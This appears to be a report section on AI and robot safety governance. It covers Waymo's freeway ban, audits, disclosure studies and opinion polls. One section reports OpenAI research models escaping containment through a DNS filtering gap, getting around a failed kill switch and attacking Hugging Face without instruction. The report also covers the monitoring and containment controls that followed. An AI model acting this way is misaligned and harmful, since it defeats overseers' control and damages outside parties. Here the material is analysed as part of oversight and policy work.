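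On 11 November the California DMV ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, calling its driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction covers Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing. To return, Waymo must provide enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

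Waymo went further than the order required and suspended freeway driving in the rest of the country, a sensible response to a fault that the whole fleet might share. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where freeways had been open to Waymo's cars, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Safety problems had now halted the company's freeway rides in California twice that year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

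Two recalls followed. At the end of November, Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that one of them did not yet have a fix. A recall without a fix at least puts the defect on the public record, but until there is a fix, safety depends on keeping the cars out of situations where the defect is dangerous.

Much less is public about the cause than in the Cruise case. The DMV's statement and Waymo's reply establish what the cars did, but not whether they failed to detect the closure, detected but misinterpreted it, or followed a map that showed an open lane. Each of these problems would need a different correction, so outsiders have no good way to judge whether the next correction will last longer than the one in May.

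The 82% figure does not count against the DMV's decision to ground Waymo's cars, because Waymo's comparison covers surface streets but not freeways. The incidents harmed nobody, but that is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Engineers count a robot's failed protective stop as a dangerous failure even when nobody is in front of it, and a car that drives into a closure full of workers should be counted the same way.

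The incidents show that one kind of dangerous behaviour came back after Waymo had tried to correct it. That is a good reason to restrict the cars where the behaviour occurs, but not to take them off city streets, where the evidence favours them. The ban does not show that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers on freeways. Human drivers also enter construction zones, sometimes with fatal results, and a fair comparison would need the number of such intrusions per million freeway miles for both.

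### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

The third case involves research models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had not yet released to the public. It belongs with the other two because the models affected computers outside the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the models, running with reduced safeguards during tests of their hacking ability, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and, in a July 2026 attack, parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

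In response, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its monitoring and containment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Another model later escaped containment.

On 20 September, an agent was training on a search task, and OpenAI's network was supposed to send all its requests to an offline copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) explains that the agent found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses. The agent reached the public internet through this gap and used a public chatbot service.

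OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools, until 1 October. The response was broad for a limited breach, but it was reasonable because other runs might have had the same gap.

The network restriction failed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company's monitors detected the model's access, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch also failed. If so, two of the three layers meant to contain the agent did not work, and the company was relying on monitoring to raise the alarm.

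### Safety cases and the new safeguards

OpenAI could state exactly which of its assumptions had been wrong because it had written them down in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI explained in its incident report that the safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. In a simple safety case for this training run, the main claim might be that the agent cannot harm outside computers. One supporting claim would be that it cannot reach them, and the evidence would be tests of the network filter.

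The method's main advantage is that it makes an argument easier to challenge. A reviewer can ask who tested the filter and whether the tests included requests for website addresses. The method also makes the consequences of a failure clearer. The agent reached the internet, which disproved the claim that it could not, so everything that depended on that claim had to be re-examined.

A safety case can also contain errors that nobody notices until an incident. Waymo makes one before it releases a new driving system, and its cars still drove into construction closures. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous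 for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because a more capable model may behave in ways no earlier model did.

The company had begun to change its controls by October. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported on 23 October that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. On 18 November the company set out the rest of its approach in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. As EconoTimes summarises it, the safeguards now depend on how far a model has come:

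- During research, a model trains in an isolated environment behind network barriers. Teams of OpenAI's models regularly try to break out, monitors track everything the most capable models do, and any contact with the internet pauses the work automatically.
- Before employees can use a model with the internet and company systems, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions.
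- Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and examines the alerts from employees' use, and outside parties test the most capable models.

A model and its safeguards have to pass a review before each new stage. OpenAI has held back models that needed more time to meet its standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra.

It has also built a new system, called Control Room, that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of receiving the instruction. If Control Room becomes unavailable, output from the most capable research models stops. This follows an old principle of machine safety, that a machine should be left in its safe state when its control is lost. A robot's protective stop follows the same principle when it engages because a sensor has lost power.

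The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automated system orders the stop. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, and OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. A faster stop would have made no difference during those days, but better monitoring might have, so the automatic pause after any internet contact is probably the more important change.

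Several of these measures are structural controls of the kind Singapore's guidelines recommend, and they address the failures of July and September. Public evidence that they work is limited, consisting mainly of OpenAI's own descriptions, which do not include how often its models succeed when they try to break out. The company does not claim that its isolated environments cannot be breached. It has since invited outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, to examine its safeguards, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

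### More than 80 incidents

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state alleges that the company endangered the public by using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that in the weeks before the July attack it missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped. The California Attorney General's Office describes the attack as the coordinated work of hundreds of agents. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

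The complaint focuses almost as much on disclosure as on the incidents. The state accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knows of, and of answering subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches* (2026) reports that, according to the suit, the company disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, the case closely resembles Cruise's, because in both cases the authorities had to decide what to restrict without facts the company already had.

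OpenAI now lets employees nominate incidents for public disclosure and refers any disagreement to its internal Safety Advisory Group, so the company still decides what outsiders learn. Driverless car operators have less discretion, because NHTSA requires them to report every crash in which someone was allegedly injured, and can investigate if the reports look incomplete. This reporting rule allowed the government to penalise Cruise for breaking it.

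OpenAI argues that pausing also has a drawback, because a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. The company therefore proposed requiring all developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing agreed capability thresholds. It did not specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check. The argument about competition is plausible, but it also suits a company that is defending its conduct in court and would like its rivals to bear the same burden.

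The figure of 80 incidents is hard to interpret, for the same reason as the 77 robot accidents in OSHA's records. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many test runs it came from, how serious most of the incidents were, or how many escapes the monitors missed. A laboratory with better monitoring would find more incidents, and could look worse than one that didn't monitor its agents. To compare developers, regulators would need a common definition of an escape and the number of hours that agents ran, much as NHTSA's reports and Waymo's published mileage let people calculate a crash rate.

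## Audits and disclosure: whether organisations do what the guidelines say

Regulators were slow to learn the most important facts about the Cruise crash because the company held the evidence. Audits and public disclosure can show outsiders what a company is doing before anything goes wrong. How much outsiders learn depends on who checks, what they examine and how much of the result they publish.

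### Five kinds of check

Suppose a manufacturer says its warehouse robot always stops for people. The manufacturer, the customer or an independent body could check this, and an outsider would learn something different from each check.

| Kind of check | Who does it | What an outsider can usually learn |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The manufacturer | What the manufacturer claims and who is responsible for the claim |
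| Customer's check | The company buying the robot | Little beyond the fact that the customer went ahead, since the results tend to stay private |
| Third-party inspection | An independent body that examines a particular machine or site | That the machine or site passed on that day, for the hazards inspected |
| Certification | An independent body that attests that a product or process meets a standard | Which standard, product version and functions the certificate covers |
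| Public disclosure | The company, which publishes its own evidence | Whatever the company chose to publish, which anyone can then examine |

Independent checks are not always the most thorough. Customers who test a robot on their own sloping floor may find a braking problem that a certifier's laboratory would miss. The EU's Machinery Regulation also allows self-declaration, letting manufacturers assess most machines themselves. The weakness of self-declaration is that outsiders have to trust the manufacturer's result, at least until an authority asks for the documents.

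### The field inspection of Digit

In November 2025 Agility announced that its humanoid, Digit, had passed a safety inspection at an online retailer's warehouse in the United States. The inspector was a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory, a private laboratory that OSHA, the workplace-safety regulator, recognises as competent to test products. OSHA does not approve the products itself, so Agility overstates the result when it calls Digit a "regulatory-approved asset".

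Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* explains that such audits look for mechanical, shock and interaction hazards on site. The equipment has to meet established safety standards and be consistent with the employer's legal duty to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards. Agility's account doesn't name the laboratory, include its report or say whether anyone worked beside the robot.

The inspection probably did not cover work among people, because every deployed Digit works behind physical barriers. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*, a market-research report, states that the barriers are there because the robot cannot yet detect humans. If the inspection did not cover such work, the pass is useful evidence about the installation, including its barriers, but almost no evidence about whether Digit would avoid hitting a packer in an open aisle. The result will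 no longer apply once Agility removes the barriers.

Agility acknowledges that these evaluations are specific to a site but argues that passing one "proves that Digit is ready for real-world applications". One pass cannot prove that, because another warehouse might have a steeper floor or a gate that staff leave open. The task may also change. Agility reports that the approval allowed it to extend Digit's work from putwalls (racks of compartments for sorting orders) to recycling totes. Without the laboratory's report, an outsider cannot tell which of the two tasks the laboratory inspected.

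Agility Robotics states that it built Digit to comply with six American and international standards, none of which is specifically for two-legged robots. An outside laboratory also inspected the robot at a working site. The planned ISO standard for self-balancing machines was not available, so the laboratory had no dedicated requirement for judging the danger of a fall. The inspection is still better evidence than Agility's own declaration, because the laboratory could have failed the robot.

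### A supplier that inspects its customers' robots

NVIDIA, the chipmaker, sells a computer for robots and the safety software that runs on it, under the name Halos. It also runs a laboratory that inspects robots built with them. As NVIDIA describes it, the process has three steps:

1. A robot maker asks the laboratory to check that it has built the Halos safety, AI and cybersecurity requirements into its product correctly.
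2. NVIDIA's experts assess the product, relying on earlier assessments of the Halos parts, and issue an inspection certificate and a report.
3. The maker takes the certificate to an outside agency, such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, which decides whether to certify the whole system.

The laboratory had 43 member companies when NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics in June 2026: 23 worked on robots, 16 on driverless vehicles and 4 on both. Agility has joined and is using the laboratory to inspect Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity before it seeks final certification.

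NVIDIA has a conflict of interest as an inspector. If its inspectors found a fault in the Halos computer, it would reflect badly on one of NVIDIA's own products. If they failed too many robots, manufacturers might choose another supplier. NVIDIA's venture arm has also invested in Agility, the maker of Digit, according to Sacra's *Agility Robotics*, so NVIDIA is Agility's supplier, inspector and part-owner. NVIDIA also helps write the rules, contributing to ISO's planned standard for self-balancing robots and convening work on IEC 61508, a basic standard for functional safety.

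An accreditation body examines whether an inspection laboratory is fit to do its work. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredited NVIDIA's laboratory under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. Controls, Drives & Automation's *Full-stack safety system for physical AI* (2026) quotes ANSI's president, Laurie Locascio, as saying that the accreditation confirms the laboratory's "competence and impartiality".

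Accreditation is a safeguard because ANAB can withdraw it. But it mostly concerns how the laboratory is organised and operates, and cannot guarantee that every judgement is sound. The outside certification agency is probably the stronger protection, because it has its own reputation to defend and NVIDIA's certificate alone does not complete the process.

The agency may look less closely because NVIDIA has already looked. NVIDIA promotes the scheme by saying that manufacturers need not have the platform re-evaluated from scratch, which greatly reduces the time and cost of certification. But if the first assessment missed a fault, that fault could pass into every robot built on the platform. Outside agencies have also assessed parts of the platform, which reduces this risk. NVIDIA could reduce it further by publishing how many products its laboratory has failed, and why.

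### What exactly passed?

One of NVIDIA's own examples shows why the scope of an inspection matters. Driverless forklifts often slow to a crawl inside a lorry trailer because their sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles. In NVIDIA's design, cameras in the building monitor the loading area. While the forklift is inside the trailer and nobody is in the area, a separate safety processor suspends the forklift's onboard protection so that the forklift can work at full speed. The processor restores the protection as soon as a worker enters the area or the images become unreliable, for example because steam covers a lens.

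TÜV Rheinland inspected this as a safety concept. Such an inspection can establish that the design makes sense if the cameras see the whole area, but not that a particular warehouse has placed its cameras correctly or that nobody has since stacked pallets in front of one. A buyer who read only "inspected by TÜV Rheinland" could easily assume that somebody had checked for both camera placement and obstructions.

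Many companies that sell AI agents to businesses hold information security certificates, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001. These can be good evidence that a company protects its customers' data, but the audits behind them don't test whether an agent will pay the same invoice twice.

### What developers publish about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic study of disclosure. It covers 30 software agents available at the end of 2025: 12 chat assistants with tools (such as Claude Code), 5 agents that operate a browser or a computer, and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents. The team chose them from 95 candidates. Each agent had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, change things through its tools and handle varied tasks. It also had to be widely searched for or come from a major developer.

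For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields, on matters from price to emergency stops. They used only public information and did not test the agents. Each researcher was responsible for certain fields across all 30 agents, so that one person's standards applied to every company, and a second researcher reviewed each entry. They wrote "None" when they could confirm that something did not exist, and "None found" when they had looked for it and failed to find it. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% replied, and four companies offered substantive comments.

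The researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%), compared with about 8% of all other entries. Business platforms had the highest share of gaps, at 66%, and chat assistants the lowest, at 44%.

| What the public documents showed | Agents (out of 30) |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A company safety framework | 15 |
| Results on tests of ability | 9 |
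| An isolated environment for the agent's actions | 9 |
| A safety document on the agent itself | 4 |
| Safety testing by a third party | 3 |

ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use were the only four of the 30 agents with their own safety documents. Developers had published no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30. Only Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex had documented outside testing. Large developers generally reported the most. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one.

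Developers often publish a safety document for the language model but not for the agent they build from it. The model's document is a poor substitute, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. A model that gives sensible answers about deleting files may still delete the wrong ones when it has access to a company's archive. HubSpot's platform for business agents shows how a risk can end up being no company's responsibility, because HubSpot cannot foresee every use and the business that deploys an agent cannot inspect its model. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tested its defences against hackers, but does not give the method or the results.

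Singapore's guidelines ask organisations to tell people when they are dealing with an agent. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of doing this by default for 21 of the 30 agents in their Index. But they stopped collecting data on 31 December 2025, weeks before Singapore published the guidelines, so the Index can't measure compliance, though it gives a baseline for judging later progress. It also doesn't cover robots or how agents behave in groups. It shows that almost all the agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a business that combines agents from several suppliers may still be relying on one model.

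### Silence and missing safeguards

The Index is strong evidence of what developers publish, but much weaker evidence of what they do. The University of Cambridge blurred this difference in its announcement of the study, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, by accusing developers of "withholding evidence" of their safety practices. That may be true of some companies, but a blank field could also mean that the company never ran the test, or that it published the results somewhere the researchers did not look. The researchers searched in English and Mandarin, and warn that Chinese developers in particular may follow standards without publicly documenting that they do.

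Companies sometimes have good reasons to keep evidence confidential. A detailed account of how an agent resists hidden instructions could help an attacker write better ones. NVIDIA shares its guidance on using Halos in safety systems only with people who sign a confidentiality agreement, so a worker beside a robot that uses Halos cannot read it.

An auditor could examine confidential evidence and publish a conclusion without the details. For this to help the public, the auditor would have to say what it examined, which version of the system it tested and what it left out. Otherwise, outsiders would learn little more from "passed an independent audit" than from no disclosure at all.

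Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that governments may need to require structured reporting. The Index supports the first conclusion, because outsiders could not assess most of these widely used agents from public documents. It doesn't establish what governments should require developers to report. A rule that every developer publish a safety document might produce 30 documents that are too different to compare.

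### Have companies kept earlier promises?

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing of their models and protection of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the companies scored zero.

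The team scored what companies had disclosed, so these figures have the same weakness as the Index. A company could guard its weights well, say nothing and score zero. Silence is also easier to defend on security than on any other subject. The low scores therefore show only that 11 companies gave the public no way of knowing whether they had kept their promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their public commitments, in a form others can verify.

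### The White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic made new promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. On 3 December they agreed deadlines with the government. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

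The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described part of its terms as "police yourselves". The new dates make compliance somewhat easier to check, since outsiders can ask each company in January whether it has an auditor. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The list of deadlines also has no date for publishing their findings. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a narrow audit of one model.

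The companies will also choose and pay their auditors. This is normal in financial auditing, where detailed public standards limit what an accountant can approve. AI auditors have few such standards, and under the accord each company will set its own minimum for the controls.

The reported terms concern AI models and do not mention robots. The planned controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That would cover an incident like the agents' attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover a robot that hits a packer while using only its permitted systems, or a group of agents that overspends a budget through payments each agent is allowed to make. Google and Nvidia both supply technology for robots and could ask their auditors to examine it, but none of the reported terms requires them to.

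### The Paris Call

In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, governments and companies promise more openness but set no dates (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Developers promise to disclose their models' known risks and to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training. The signatories also want to share information about serious incidents sooner.

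A standard format could make it much easier to compare companies' results, which the AI Agent Index found very difficult. One passage of the text commits the signatories to safety standards "with credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", but the paragraph on developers weakens this by saying that they will support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices. A developer that sees no need for an outside evaluator could argue that it has met this commitment.

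Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the declaration has little force. It contains no shared limits on risk, so no test result would oblige a signatory to stop. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Sources differ on who did. Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies, while the Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaving out the Japanese company Sakana AI.

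Supporters of the Paris Call can reply that a declaration with strict limits would have attracted fewer signatures, and that common methods of evaluation have to come before common limits. This is a reasonable defence of the declaration as a first step, but a less convincing reason for the public to rely on the signatories now.

The declaration deals with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and doesn't mention robots or multi-agent systems. It does cover growing autonomy and loss of control, which could include a group of agents escaping from a test. But neither the declaration nor the reported terms of the accord would require a warehouse to test its agents together as well as individually.

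## Surveys: what the public trusts and wants

Much of the polling on embodied AI is about driverless cars, and pollsters have asked some of the same questions for years. They can ask people whether they would get into one, even though few people will ever read a safety case or an inspection certificate.

### How Americans feel about driverless cars

In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults, "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" Only 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, 16% somewhat comfortable, 28% not too comfortable, and 43% not at all comfortable. The margin of error was 1.6 percentage points.

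In May, YouGov asked 1,112 American citizens whether a car with an average human driver or a driverless car is currently safer to ride in (*Driverless Cars*, 2026). Of those surveyed, 65% chose the car with a human driver, 7% chose the driverless car, and the rest saw no difference or weren't sure. Waymo's cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets, so trust seems to lag well behind the evidence. However, the question was about driverless cars in general, and Waymo's record doesn't cover other companies' cars or freeways.

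People also worry about the economic effects of driverless cars, and safety improvements will not address those worries. When YouGov asked about the disadvantages of driverless taxis, 59% chose job losses for human drivers, the same share as chose technical malfunctions. KPBS (2026) reported an analysis of older Pew data from 4,631 adults, which found that about 85% expected driverless cars to eliminate jobs and 46% expected them to widen the income gap.

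### Differences between countries and uses

Britons are even warier of driverless taxis than Americans are. YouGov asked 1,002 Americans which taxi they would take if price and convenience were the same, and 78% chose one with a human driver. When YouGov asked 1,000 British adults in October 2025, 85% chose the human driver and 6% the driverless taxi. In January 2026 YouGov asked 5,168 British adults whether fully driverless cars "should or should not be allowed on British roads", and 62% were against and 20% in favour.

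A YouGov study of eight countries, published in November 2026, found Britons the most wary of driverless cars, with 73% uneasy about them. The other countries were France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Singapore and the United States. According to AutoSpies' *The Verdict Is In And The Brits Lead The World* (2026), Singapore was the outlier, with 43% positive. This is not good evidence that Singapore's guidelines raise trust, because IMDA's framework covers AI agents, not cars, and Singapore differs from the other seven countries in many other ways.

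The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports, from an annual survey, that American drivers were more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways than with automated cars, taxis or buses. Most Londoners would also be comfortable on a self-driving train, especially with a staff member on board, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology*. This preference for trains is reasonable because a train on its own track encounters far fewer unexpected situations than a car.

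Opinions about AI in healthcare also vary with the task, so a single figure for "trust in AI" would hide differences. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. People were most open to AI that translates for patients and least open to AI that decides insurance claims. For tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, 60% were uncomfortable with AI and 30% were comfortable.

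### Riders and non-riders

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea than people who haven't. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) describes a survey of 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026. Among those who had taken a ride, 72% would feel comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports that 40% of riders in Pew's survey would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of non-riders.

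The surveys can't show whether riding in a self-driving car makes people trust the cars more, because people who already trust them are the most likely to try one. Matthew Conde, a spokesman for AAA Idaho, part of the American Automobile Association (AAA), may be right to expect some fears to subside quickly with personal experience.

By Batur and Pendyala's figures, the whole gap between riders and non-riders could arise even if riding had never changed anyone's mind, provided that comfortable people were about eight times as likely to take a ride. About 7% of adults had taken one. In a group of 1,000 adults, about 246 would be comfortable, 50 of whom had ridden, and 754 would be uncomfortable, 20 of whom had ridden. So about 20% of the comfortable people would have tried a driverless car, compared with just under 3% of the uncomfortable ones.

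A difference that large is plausible. Adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those aged 65 or over (12.8% versus 1.1%), and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college education or an associate degree. The groups more likely to have ridden were also more comfortable with the cars. Batur and Pendyala accurately call experience the strongest predictor of comfort, but they also write that it "shapes" attitudes, which a single survey can't establish.

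Pew's wording could widen the gap further, because somebody who tried a driverless car once, hated it and never went back might well answer no to "Do you ever ride in a driverless car". Estimates of the number of riders also differ. James, in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, reports that 10% told Gallup in October 2025 that they had ridden in a driverless car, twice Pew's later figure. Some people may be counting cars with driver assistance, which still need a human ready to take over.

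Comparing places with and without a service avoids part of the problem, because most residents had no say in where Waymo launched. InsideEVs reports that 56% of women in Waymo's service areas worried more about the safety of driverless cars than about harassment or assault by a human driver, compared with 69% of women elsewhere. Living near the cars may make people less worried, but Waymo has chosen large cities, whose residents may have been more open to the cars anyway. About 70% of parents in its service areas still would not let their children ride.

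### What happened to fear over nine years

AAA has asked American drivers since 2016 whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. These are the results reported for eight of its surveys:

| Survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| 2016 | About 75% |
| Early 2017 | About 75% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

The rise in April 2018 fits the idea that accidents frighten people. Hawkins reported in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* that it followed several high-profile crashes, two of them fatal.

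The larger rise in 2023 doesn't fit as well. AAA published that result in March, seven months before the Cruise crash in San Francisco. AAA's director of automotive research told Automotive Fleet that AAA had not expected such a dramatic fall in trust. Fear was two percentage points lower in the first survey after the crash. AAA pointed to well-publicised incidents when it released the 2024 result, according to Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*, but incidents can at most explain why fear stayed high that year.

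Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. Kelley Blue Book reports a margin of error of 4.4 points for the 2025 survey. If the 2024 survey had a similar margin, chance could plausibly explain a change of up to about 6 points, including the fall from 66% to 61%. AAA also interviewed people by telephone in 2018 but used a panel of households in 2025, so comparisons across the whole period are less reliable than those between neighbouring years.

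The AAA Foundation, a research charity that AAA established, has asked about 2,000 people a year the same questions since 2019. It asks how comfortable drivers would be with full automation in various vehicles. Comfort with robotaxis and trust that a fully automated car would avoid a crash both fell significantly between 2019 and 2025, while commercial robotaxi services were expanding. The Foundation suggests that news coverage of dangerous behaviour, such as automated cars passing stopped school buses, may have contributed. That coverage could explain only part of the decline, because the last survey was in the summer of 2025, several months before Waymo's recall over the school-bus problem.

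The Foundation also compared the answers of 316 drivers who took part both in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. Of the about 49 who had originally wanted a fully automated car, 57% later preferred less automation. This is weak evidence of disillusionment, because the group was small and people at the top of a scale can only move down. Similarly, almost half of those who had wanted no automation later wanted some.

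Gallup's results also point to lower trust. In 2018, 28% of Americans thought roads would be safest if all or most cars were driverless, and by October 2025, 19% did. The share who would own or lease a driverless car stayed at 19%, although more people expected them to become common within five years.

Public opinion of driverless cars seems to have improved recently. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) found that 26% of Americans were enthusiastic about their development in March 2025, and the share was 32% in May 2026. The share expecting a positive effect on road safety rose from 19% in an earlier YouGov survey to 28%. Waymo's growth may have helped, but these surveys don't separate its effect from that of advertising, news or familiarity with other kinds of AI. The May survey also came before California barred Waymo from its freeways in November.

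### Which safeguards people ask for

Support for more regulation is strong. In YouGov's May 2026 survey, 71% of Americans wanted driverless cars to be more regulated, including 49% who wanted much more, and only 6% wanted less. FOX 4's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey in Austin, Dallas and Houston in which 80–83% supported requiring companies to report every collision to the government, and 72–79% supported mandatory fines. The organisation behind the survey, Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States, appears to be a campaign group, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

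People also want a human to be able to step in. Three in four of Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and an equal share thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport. Riders were about as likely to want these things as non-riders, so if riding does increase trust, it apparently doesn't make people think oversight is unnecessary. In healthcare, too, Yam and colleagues found that Americans largely didn't want AI to work without human review.

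When YouGov asked about the disadvantages of driverless taxis, 40% of respondents chose confusion over liability after accidents, fewer than chose malfunctions (59%) or trouble with unexpected situations (53%). Neither YouGov's published questions nor Batur and Pendyala's cover independent testing or certification, so they don't show whether an inspection like the one Digit passed would reassure anyone.

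People who want a safeguard would not necessarily trust a system that had it. A person who tells YouGov that driverless cars need much more regulation may mean "I would ride in one if the rules were stricter" or "I don't want them here". The second is probably common, since older people were both more likely to want much more regulation and more worried about the cars. Among people aged 65 and over, 73% wanted much more regulation and 47% were very worried. Among those under 30, the figures were 30% and 26%. To find out whether regulation would reassure people, a pollster would at least have to ask how they would feel once it was in place.

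Some safeguards people ask for already partly exist, such as the federal rule on reporting crashes. That rule can't reassure people who don't know about it, and a stricter one might go just as unnoticed. A popular safeguard might also do little for safety. For example, a passenger who grabs the wheel after 20 minutes of reading could easily make an emergency worse.

### Why the answers may not predict behaviour

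The market for driverless taxis has grown despite these results. In March 2026 a market research group asked 2,081 American consumers whether they would ride in a robotaxi, and 53% said no. Yet companies such as Waymo seem to have no trouble finding customers, according to TechYes's report on the poll. Similarly, *Tracking Waymo's appeal* uses YouGov's 2026 brand data to show that Americans' impression of Waymo is declining while more of them would consider using it.

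A taxi company doesn't need the average person's approval, so there is no real contradiction here. If 23% of adults are at least somewhat comfortable, as in Pew's survey, a city with a million adults has 230,000 potential customers, which could be enough to fill a company's cars for years.

Survey respondents also don't have to act on their answers. Someone who has never seen a driverless taxi has to imagine one, and may picture a crash from the news. The same person might take one home from a bar at 2 a.m. if it is cheaper than other rides, arrives sooner and has just taken a friend home safely. People who say they would ride may also not do so. In YouGov's May survey, 32% said they would definitely or probably want to ride in a driverless taxi if they had the opportunity. But *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles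 County, where Waymo operates, had recently used one. Habit, price or the limits of the service area may keep willing people away.

Riding in a driverless car doesn't prove trust, since some people may get in nervously because it is the quickest way home. Pedestrians have even less choice, because they will meet the cars if a company launches in their city. Only 22% of Batur and Pendyala's respondents would feel comfortable walking or cycling near a driverless car. About one in five would be more willing to cross the street in front of a driverless car than in front of a human driver, and riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to feel this way. That trust would be calibrated only if the car is more likely than a human driver to stop.

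### Robots, agents and groups of agents

Answers about cars and healthcare software are a poor guide to what people think of robots in homes, care and workplaces. Warehouse packers can't switch workplaces the way passengers can switch taxis, and a frail person may depend on a care robot to get out of bed. People might be more worried about a robot that touches them, or less worried about one that moves at walking pace. Pollsters would have to ask about particular tasks to find out, as Yam and colleagues did for healthcare.

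A general survey question about "AI assistants" would likewise mix AI agent tasks as different as booking a meeting and paying an invoice. People's reluctance to let AI decide insurance claims suggests that they may object more when an agent has power over someone's money or medical care.

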